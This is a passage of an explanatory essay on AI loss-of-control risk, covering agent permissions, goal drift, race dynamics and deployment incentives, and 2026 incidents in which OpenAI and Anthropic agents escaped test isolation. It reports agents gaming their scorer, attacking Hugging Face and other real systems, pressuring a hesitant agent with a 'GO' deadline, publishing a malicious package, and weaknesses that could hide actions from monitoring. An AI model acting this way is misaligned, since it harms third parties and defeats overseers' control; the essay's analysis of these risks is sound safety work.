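The deployer then considers what the system could do with each affordance. A system that is very good at persuading people still can't persuade anyone outside without email or some other channel. If it can create cloud accounts and manage passwords, it can give itself more computing power or wider access. The deployer considers permissions last. Permission to run any code is especially broad because it lets the system act without its user knowing. Stix and colleagues expect people to relax these restrictions as AI systems become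 more useful.

Bengio and colleagues use a similar set of factors: criticality, access and permissions. *Criticality* is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, such as power grids, financial systems and cloud platforms. *Access* covers roughly what Stix and colleagues call affordances. For example, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Bengio and colleagues took these factors from the Apollo paper, and Charlotte Stix was one of their writers, so the similarity isn't independent support for the framework. The Apollo paper also doesn't estimate how likely loss of control is.

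### The same model in two jobs

Suppose a small investment firm uses the same model for two jobs. In the first, the model is a research assistant that can read a folder of company reports and answer questions about them. It has no internet access, can't change files and keeps no memory between questions. It could still do harm by inventing a figure or writing a misleading summary, but only if a person acts on the answer, and that person can check it against the reports first.

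In the second job, the model is a trading agent that runs for a month with the goal of increasing the value of a £100,000 account. The firm adds what it needs one step at a time, and each addition makes new harmful actions possible:

| What the firm adds | Harm possible with this alone | Harm possible together with earlier additions |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access, including posting | Publishing confidential reports or false rumours | None yet |
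| An email account | Deceiving clients, or asking an employee for a password | Using details found online to make a false message convincing |
| Permission to trade and pay bills | Losing the money on reckless trades | Betting against a company's shares and then spreading a rumour about it; paying a stranger to do something the agent can't |
| A server on which it can run any code | Deleting records or running a harmful program | Renting a second server with the firm's money and continuing there after the firm shuts down the first |
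| A month without review | Hiding a loss until it is too large to recover | Carrying out a plan in small steps that look harmless on the day |

The model is the same in both jobs. The table describes what the agent *could* do, and whether it would do any of it depends on its propensity.

Money and computing power are especially important because an agent can exchange them for other things. An agent with money can buy access that the firm never gave it. Computing power lets it run more programs at once, and a server that belongs to somebody else gives it a place to run that the firm doesn't control.

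Many of the worst actions in the table need several additions at once. The agent can't rent a second server without money, and money alone doesn't give it code to run there. Five additions can form 26 combinations of two or more. Most may be harmless, but somebody who approves each addition separately could easily miss a harmful combination. Because many of the worst actions depend on several additions, removing one can prevent several kinds of harm. Without permission to pay, for instance, the agent would have to find somebody else to pay for the second server.

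Experiments suggest that the individual steps are plausible. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model in at least one laboratory study copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server when it had the chance. In tests from 2025, models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to get cloud computing. Later models may do better, and the trading agent doesn't have to pass those checks if the firm gives it an already verified account.

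The expected loss also grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run, the number of agents and the money each one controls, so doubling all three makes it about eight times larger. Suppose that each day the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something that loses the whole £100,000. Over 30 days the chance is about 0.3%, so the expected loss is about £300. If the firm runs 100 of these agents, each with its own £100,000, the expected loss is about £30,000, and there is a 26% chance that at least one account is lost.

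This calculation assumes that the chance stays the same every day and that the agents fail independently. Neither assumption is safe.

### A long unsupervised run

A longer run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake and more time to carry out a plan. It also lets a mistake go unnoticed for longer. Long runs would be even more dangerous if agents became less reliable or gradually changed their goals as they went on, but the evidence on this is mixed.

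One test, Vending-Bench, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of work on long-running agents, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. Performance varied a lot from run to run instead of declining smoothly. The meltdowns were not clearly linked to the context window (the text a model can take into account at once) filling up. A firm that tried its trading agent once and made a profit would therefore have learned little about the worst runs.

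Long runs create another problem when the record of the work no longer fits in the context window. The software then has to shorten the record, and it usually keeps what seems useful for the task. *The Horizon Gap* notes that this can delete safety instructions from the start of the run, because an instruction that hasn't come up again looks irrelevant until the agent breaks it. If the firm told the trading agent on the first day never to borrow money, that instruction might be gone when a loan first looked attractive three weeks later, and the agent could break the rule without having any new goal.

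An agent's goal may also shift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that many agents were vulnerable to this when material that built up during a task pushed them towards something else. The drift could also pass from one agent to another. Most models did very well on tests with a single question and answer, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. Small changes to the initial instructions consistently changed how agents behaved, which suggests that deployers should state every important constraint explicitly.

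But more steps don't always have a larger effect. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) kept the model and tasks the same but varied the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. It measured how far the model's beliefs about a task differed from those it had in a basic harness. The difference was clear from the first step, but it didn't rise steadily with any of the five alternative harnesses. With one, it rose from 0.404 after one step to 0.479 after 20, and with another it fell from 0.436 to 0.413. Twenty steps is very short compared with a month of trading, so this doesn't rule out drift over longer periods.

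It is also unclear how well people could prevent drift. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses splitting a long goal into smaller tasks that are easier to align, and training agents to check periodically whether they are still pursuing the original goal. It treats both as plausible hypotheses, but its review found no benchmark that measures whether either method preserves a goal over hours or days.

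### Many copies at once

Running many copies of a model saves time, but the copies share its weaknesses. If a firm has 100 copies each trading a separate account, an unusual market could make them all fail, and the firm could lose all 100 accounts on the same day. The expected loss is the same as if the copies failed independently, but a firm that could survive losing one account might not survive losing all of them. Having one copy check another's work also helps less than it seems to, since both may miss the same error.

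Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a well-behaved model stays well behaved in a team. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used the company's model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants and had to write a business proposal. The researchers based these on cases in which US federal agencies took action against companies, such as a bank that raised its profits through discriminatory lending. The other two were programming tasks. One was to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, where false stories tended to be the most popular. The other was to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis while keeping costs down.

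Another AI model graded the consultants' proposals for business value and for ethics. It graded ethics from 1 to 7, based on the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Teams scored higher than single agents on business value but averaged 2.92 points lower on ethics, partly because single agents refused more often and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a task about increasing the use of a social media platform, for instance, single agents scored 6.53 on ethics and teams scored 3.41.

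An AI grader might prefer cautious wording, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. The raters didn't know how each proposal had been produced. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The AI grader's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, so the people found a smaller gap in the same direction.

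The transcripts suggest that this happened partly because a manager agent split up the work. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics at all, while single agents had the whole problem in front of them and always discussed ethics. When a team member did object, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, so its objection never reached the final proposal. In one run of the news task, an agent came up with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent approved the strategy even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

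These results suggest that splitting a long goal into smaller tasks can be risky, since that is how the teams came to overlook ethics. They also weaken Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, because Opus 4.1 could give good moral reasons when it worked alone, but teams of the same model still produced much worse proposals.

The researchers gave the single agent a list of the team's roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them, so that role-playing alone wouldn't explain the difference. They also tried 90 different teams of 3 to 16 agents, and the way they organised the teams made little difference to the gap. But agents in a team also divide up the work and pass messages, so the experiment doesn't show what 100 identical agents would do if they worked separately.

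The ethics gap between single agents and teams depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 in the news task because single agents and teams improved by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 had a large gap, like Opus 4.1. Shen and colleagues mostly found no gap with two OpenAI models, though one of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team.

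The tasks were also designed to make business success conflict with ethics, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary work. The agents wrote harmful proposals and programs for a client, which is bad behaviour but far from trying to gain power or avoid shutdown.

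## Why would anyone deploy a system that might be unsafe?

Somebody has to give an AI agent a bank account, a server or a month without review, and sensible people might refuse to do that for a system they don't trust. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) raises this objection with a comparison to aircraft. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, especially after the first accidents, so crashes wouldn't be constant. Likewise, if engineers couldn't give house-cleaning robots the right goals, they would probably struggle to sell any, and few robots would be in homes where they could harm a pet.

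Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agrees that many incentives favour safety. He notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But passengers had boarded those planes because they believed the planes were safe. The objection is strongest when people know that a system is dangerous and would suffer themselves if it failed. Much of Carlsmith's reply covers cases where one of those conditions is missing.

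### Beliefs, benefits and costs

Carlsmith imagines a company or government deciding whether to deploy a highly capable AI system. The system will seek power in ways nobody intended, but the decision-makers may not know this. Their choice depends on how likely they think the system is to be safe, and on what they expect to gain or lose in either case.

People could misjudge the risk because they ran too few tests, or because the system will meet situations after release that the tests didn't cover. They may never have seen the kind of failure that makes the system unsafe. A capable system might also have deceived them.

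Decision-makers could gain profit, power or prestige, or help to cure a disease, if the system turns out to be safe. They might also want to keep up with a rival or deploy before someone else does. Some of these benefits don't require the system to be safe. A company can earn money for two years from a system that goes wrong in the third, and it may expect to contain the damage when that happens. Decision-makers have to weigh these benefits against the risk of lawsuits, a ruined reputation, and harm to themselves, their families and everyone else.

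Carlsmith presents the decision as a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits. If p is the chance that the decision-makers give to the system being unsafe, they deploy it when

(1 − p) × gain if safe > p × loss if unsafe

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would gain $10 billion from deploying a safe system and lose $40 billion from deploying an unsafe one. It would deploy any system it thinks has less than a 20% chance of being unsafe. Carlsmith calls this a toy model, since real decision-makers disagree with each other and may never do the calculation.

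The calculation doesn't cover a system that escapes during testing, where the only relevant decision was how securely to test it.

### When other people bear the loss

The company in this example counts only its own gains and losses. Suppose society as a whole would gain $50 billion from a safe system and lose $2 trillion from an unsafe one. Deploying the system is then worthwhile for society only if its chance of being unsafe is below about 2.4%. A company that puts the risk at 10% would still deploy it, even if that estimate is correct. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emitters don't bear most of the harm they cause.

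A company's directors could die in a catastrophe caused by their own AI system, whereas polluters usually suffer little harm from their own emissions, and only after a long delay. Carlsmith doubts that the risk of dying would always deter people. A single deployment may add only a little to the danger, even if many deployments together add a lot. People have also often risked their lives for power, military victory or scientific discovery.

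Competition can make a company accept more risk. If the company expects to lose $10 billion of business by letting a rival release first, it would deploy at a risk of up to 40% instead of 20%. The rival may reason the same way, and both could end up taking risks that neither wanted. Carlsmith doesn't think this is inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, but they haven't kept lowering their safety standards to win, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces prevent it.

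### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far a race could reduce safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise.

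Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

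s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. This level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

If μ is 1, a team with the lowest possible capability can catch up with the most capable one by dropping all its precautions. Putting that value into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

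| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is higher when teams know about their own or each other's capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions.

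Adding teams usually increases the chance of disaster. The one exception is that extra teams can reduce it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. For example, with μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

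The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies. The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how safe its own system is, and it leaves out laws, customers and any chance to fix a mistake. Still, it shows that teams can end up in great danger even if they judge the risk correctly and all prefer a safe result.

### Twenty developers

In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If many developers can release dangerous systems, each one adds to the risk. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of a careless release. The chance that all 20 avoid one is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. To bring that down to 5%, each developer would need to reduce its own chance to about one in 400.

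Real developers' risks aren't independent. Carlsmith points out, for example, that if safe systems are easy to build, they will be easy for everyone. Suppose all the risk comes from one shared pressure, such as a price war that leads every developer to skip the same slow test. Then either all 20 are careless or none is, and the chance of at least one careless release is only 5%. If half of each developer's 5% comes from the price war and the rest is independent, the chance is about 42%.

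Correlation doesn't change the average number of careless releases, which is one in each of these examples. It makes it less likely that there will be any, but more likely that there will be several. A careless release may also lead to others if rivals hurry to catch up.

If 20 honest teams assess the same dangerous system, the team most likely to release it is the one that underestimates the danger most. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize's value. He also suggests that developers who spend less on safety may advance faster, so the least careful developers would have the most powerful systems. But he notes that developers with more money and talent may also tend to be more responsible.

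The 64% is the chance of at least one careless release, not of a catastrophe, since a careless release may do no harm. If one careless release in ten did severe damage, the chance of severe damage would be just under 10%. If the 5% applied to every release and each developer made three, the chance of at least one careless release would be about 95%.

### Systems that pass their tests

Few people would knowingly deploy a system that ignores instructions or does obvious damage, because it would be no use to them. Carlsmith therefore worries more about systems that are useful and behave well in tests but would seek power in some situation that the tests didn't include. Good test results make such a system more tempting to deploy, particularly if a competitor has something similar.

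Deception would make safety test results less informative. A system with long-term goals might have more influence once people deploy it, which would give it a reason to behave well until then. Suppose one in ten candidate systems would seek power after release, and a test catches 80% of these without failing any good ones. A system that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If the dangerous systems can recognise the test, so that it catches only 10% of them, that chance rises to about 9%. The developer may not know whether dangerous systems can recognise its test. Training may not solve the problem, because punishing a system for lying could teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect.

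Carlsmith illustrates the temptation by imagining genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people. Scientists keep them in a laboratory and give them food and entertainment in return for intellectual work. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people and would seize power if that brought them more food and entertainment. But they can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan election campaigns. In a pandemic there would be strong pressure to use them. Politicians and companies that refused their help would lose out to rivals that accepted it. As more people came to rely on them, it wouldn't be surprising if the chimpanzees eventually got an opportunity to take power.

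The chimpanzees are harder to give up than Cohen's button on Mars, because they really do provide what people want, perhaps for years, and nobody can be sure that they will ever rebel. Knowing about the danger might therefore not stop everyone. But the story is an argument only about how people would treat such a system. It assumes that the chimpanzees would seize power if they could and gives no reason to expect the same of AI systems. Thorstad doubts that AI systems would have this disposition.

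### Advisers and agents

People could avoid some of this danger by using powerful AI only for advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended this idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. In a section that another writer reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he distinguished agents from *tools*. Both work out which action would score best on some measure. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows its result and lets a person decide. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and shows the best one, but the driver can ignore it. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software can work this way, and that general AI probably could too if programmers left out the instruction to act.

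Karnofsky was an early defender of the view that the problem is careless deployment. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to outrace each other. He replied that anyone who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and wouldn't bother with theories about how to make an agent friendly either. He concluded that the right response was to use security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

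Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would lose out to agent AIs. Part of his argument is about speed. Suppose an AI system takes 90 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Removing the check would save a tenth of the time. If a better system does the job in one minute, the check takes up 10 of the 11 minutes, and removing it makes the work 11 times faster. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as the systems improve.

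People may also become less useful for checking an AI's decisions. Branwen describes chess contests in which each player could consult a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as a wrong mouse click.

Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, how long to think about a question and which outside software to use, and these choices help it learn. He adds that an agent can choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument assumes that the agent can learn when acting is unhelpful, and it leaves out rare disasters, which might make an agent less valuable to a company even if it usually does better work. Branwen accepts that laws and fear of such disasters may slow or stop the adoption of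 agents, but he thinks the pressure to use them will remain.

If a tool and an agent differ only in the last step, as in Karnofsky's distinction, anyone with a powerful tool can easily make it an agent by changing that step. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online essay, suggests that the tool might even recommend this. If someone asks it for the best plan using all their resources, those resources include the tool itself, and the best plan may be to let it act.

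Language models fit neither prediction perfectly. They learned much of what they know by predicting fixed text, which is closer to how Karnofsky expected AI to develop. But Branwen later noted that GPT-3, an early language model, could already imitate agents well, and developers have since built agents on top of such models. Branwen seems to have been right about what people would buy. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, developers built these agents because it made business sense and users wanted them.

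### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, when every team's capability is public, the leader likewise takes full precautions only if it is far enough ahead.

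Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

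OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. On 28 September, the company halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

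These decisions support the comparison with planes, because when they saw signs of danger, both companies gave up time and OpenAI held back a product. But Carlsmith would also expect these decisions, since the misbehaviour was visible in each case. They don't show what a company would do with a valuable system that had passed every test.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether it was safe to resume. On 22 October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

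Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model from that month to January is better evidence of restraint, because the company said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the six-week delay, which is substantial when leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

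Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, so it had new investors to answer to. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays "costly". A company that cared only about short-term profit would probably not have paused these releases.

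Amodei doesn't think that companies can solve the problem alone. In September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He argues for binding laws because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The pauses show that two leading companies are sometimes willing to stop, but the overall risk from the 20 developers depends heavily on the least careful one.

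He also rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Carlsmith's list of motives includes wanting to stop somebody else from getting there first.

Anthropic hopes that competition can raise standards. Amodei tells new employees who joined because of some responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the idea but thinks that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's own standards are badly inadequate.

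Both companies have also limited their agents without abandoning them. OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, for models much more capable than earlier ones. The difference between the two periods may partly reflect competition, because a company that waited that long by itself could fall behind, whereas a law would also delay its rivals.

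Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop them as it dropped its promise to pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic would therefore judge its own progress. To rule out a careless restart, it would have to say beforehand what its safeguards must achieve and then show that they achieve it.

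## What do the incidents of 2026 show?

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came after the companies' own agents broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. Nearly all of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability that involved no customers. The tests count as deployments in the wide sense because the agents could affect the outside world, although in most cases nobody had intended that.

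### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran several models through ExploitGym, a test made up of 898 exercises. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave each agent an isolated virtual computer with no internet access and no way to contact other agents, though it could install software from a library inside the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company hadn't applied all of its usual safeguards, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

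The isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some other private data. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that they also got into four accounts on four other services. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

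Many of the agents were given an impossible exercise. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An impossible exercise is open-ended in practice because the agent never reaches a point where it has succeeded and can stop. Some agents also had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

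The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without solving the exercise. But they had read a published description of the test and expected the scorer to check how they had got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

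The attack doesn't settle the dispute between Cohen and Turner about whether trained systems pursue reward, because agents given an impossible exercise couldn't finish the task and so never had to choose between finishing it and getting the score.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and joined anyway. One of them stopped because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

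METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. The attackers seem to have differed from the rest mainly because they had found the board, usually when they were stuck and looking for a way to cheat. The same models could therefore look fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on which agents somebody counted.

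The agents' behaviour only partly fits the idea of instrumental convergence. Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected logins, information and wider access for the group, as the idea predicts. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, which may explain this behaviour.

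### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- 8 May: An agent in training has to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it can't reach. It tries to get around the restriction and fails.
- Late May: Agents in training leave notes for one another and reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this.
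- 27 June: A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using an improvised message board. The staff on call advise that there is no need to stop the run.
- 5 July: The agents have overloaded the software library. OpenAI finds an administrator-level break-in, takes the library offline and makes repairs.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumes the tests. Agents are back on the internet the next day.
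- 11 to 13 July: The agents attack Hugging Face.
- 19 July: Another alert makes OpenAI investigate and start stopping the tests. On the same day, agents gain administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack and 22 days before OpenAI started to shut the tests down. The people in charge of the response on 5 July didn't know there was a message board or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen agents using one in May and June.

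A large group of agents, including the main organisers, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack. METR couldn't find out why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the following day and announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The company found a fourth case in August. In each exercise, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of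 a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the exercises. The instructions also didn't list which systems were off limits.

The models reacted differently when they came across real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked it instead. It recognised that the company was real but carried on in all four runs of the exercise. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company, then stopped when it realised that the company was real.

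Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install software. Early on, it wrote that this would be a real attack if the registry was real, but it then convinced itself that the registry was part of the simulation. It also tried and failed to get money to pay for a phone number it needed, a small example of an agent seeking money as a means to something else.

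In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Like the agents given impossible exercises, it had no easy way to give up.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later, longer assessment of the four incidents, it admits that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them carry on, and were reckless about possible harm.

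To test this, researchers restarted the models partway through the first three incidents and changed what they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when there were clearer signs that the system was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same signs without the rest of the exercise were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model, which had stopped by itself in the real incident, continued in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been partly luck.

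Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been offline, and the revised account doesn't contradict that. The mistake gave the models an opportunity, and their own tendencies affected what they did with it.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a further case on 4 August. It had given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had provided the access on purpose, so a mistaken connection can't explain this case.

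### The main cases compared

The table lists the cases that the two companies have described in most detail. The second row covers the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face.

| Case | Goal | Access intended | Access the agents had | Supervision | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Pass ExploitGym | Isolated computers and a software library | The internet, one another and parts of Hugging Face's systems | Security alerts, but no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Code run on 41 servers; private data and four code repositories taken | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest |
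| OpenAI agents and OpenAI's own systems | Pass ExploitGym | Isolated computers and a software library | Administrator control of a research cluster | The same | OpenAI had to rebuild the cluster; no effect on customers' data | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Find a flag in a fictional scenario | A simulation without internet access | The open internet | No live monitoring able to stop the run | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; access to a security company's database | PyPI removed the package after about an hour |
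| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | The same | The same | The same | User data downloaded and records deleted at one company | The model never stopped because the target was real; Anthropic found the case in July |
| Anthropic's research model | The same | The same | The same | The same | Break-in at one company | The model stopped by itself |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | The same | The same | The same | Break-ins at other organisations | Anthropic found the case in August, seven months later |

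### Four causes

These cases have several causes, and most of them have more than one.

Claude got onto the internet because people had mistakenly given it access. The September case that led OpenAI to pause training again is partly similar, because a configuration error gave the research model its opportunity. These cases fit the careless-deployment account well. Anthropic and its partner could have checked the connections before starting, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

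Permissions broader than the task required also played a part. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login to the software library, and at first they could use it to leave notes for one another without breaking into anything. The agents needed to install software but had no need to write to a shared space. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. In a simpler case from ordinary use, the coding system that wiped a company's database could do so only because it had permission to change the database.

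Supervision was too slow in almost every case. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic announced in July dates from April, so nobody noticed it for about three months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that it doubted the company's own systems would ever have found the incidents, because the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected companies that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. OpenAI had alerts, but its staff didn't act on them in time. This also fits the careless-deployment account, because Anthropic and OpenAI let agents work for many hours or days without first making sure that somebody could stop them.

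The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain as careless deployment, because the agents obtained most of their access themselves. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but the isolation failed because of previously unknown flaws in the software library. A developer can take reasonable precautions and still underestimate what its agents can do. If that were the full explanation, the attack would count against the idea that only careless deployment is dangerous.

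OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, when it knew about the administrator-level break-in and some of its staff knew that agents had been communicating. It had fixed the flaws it found but hadn't shown that the agents couldn't find others, and they found more within about a day. The first failure of isolation in May could have been bad luck, but the decision to resume looks careless even without hindsight.

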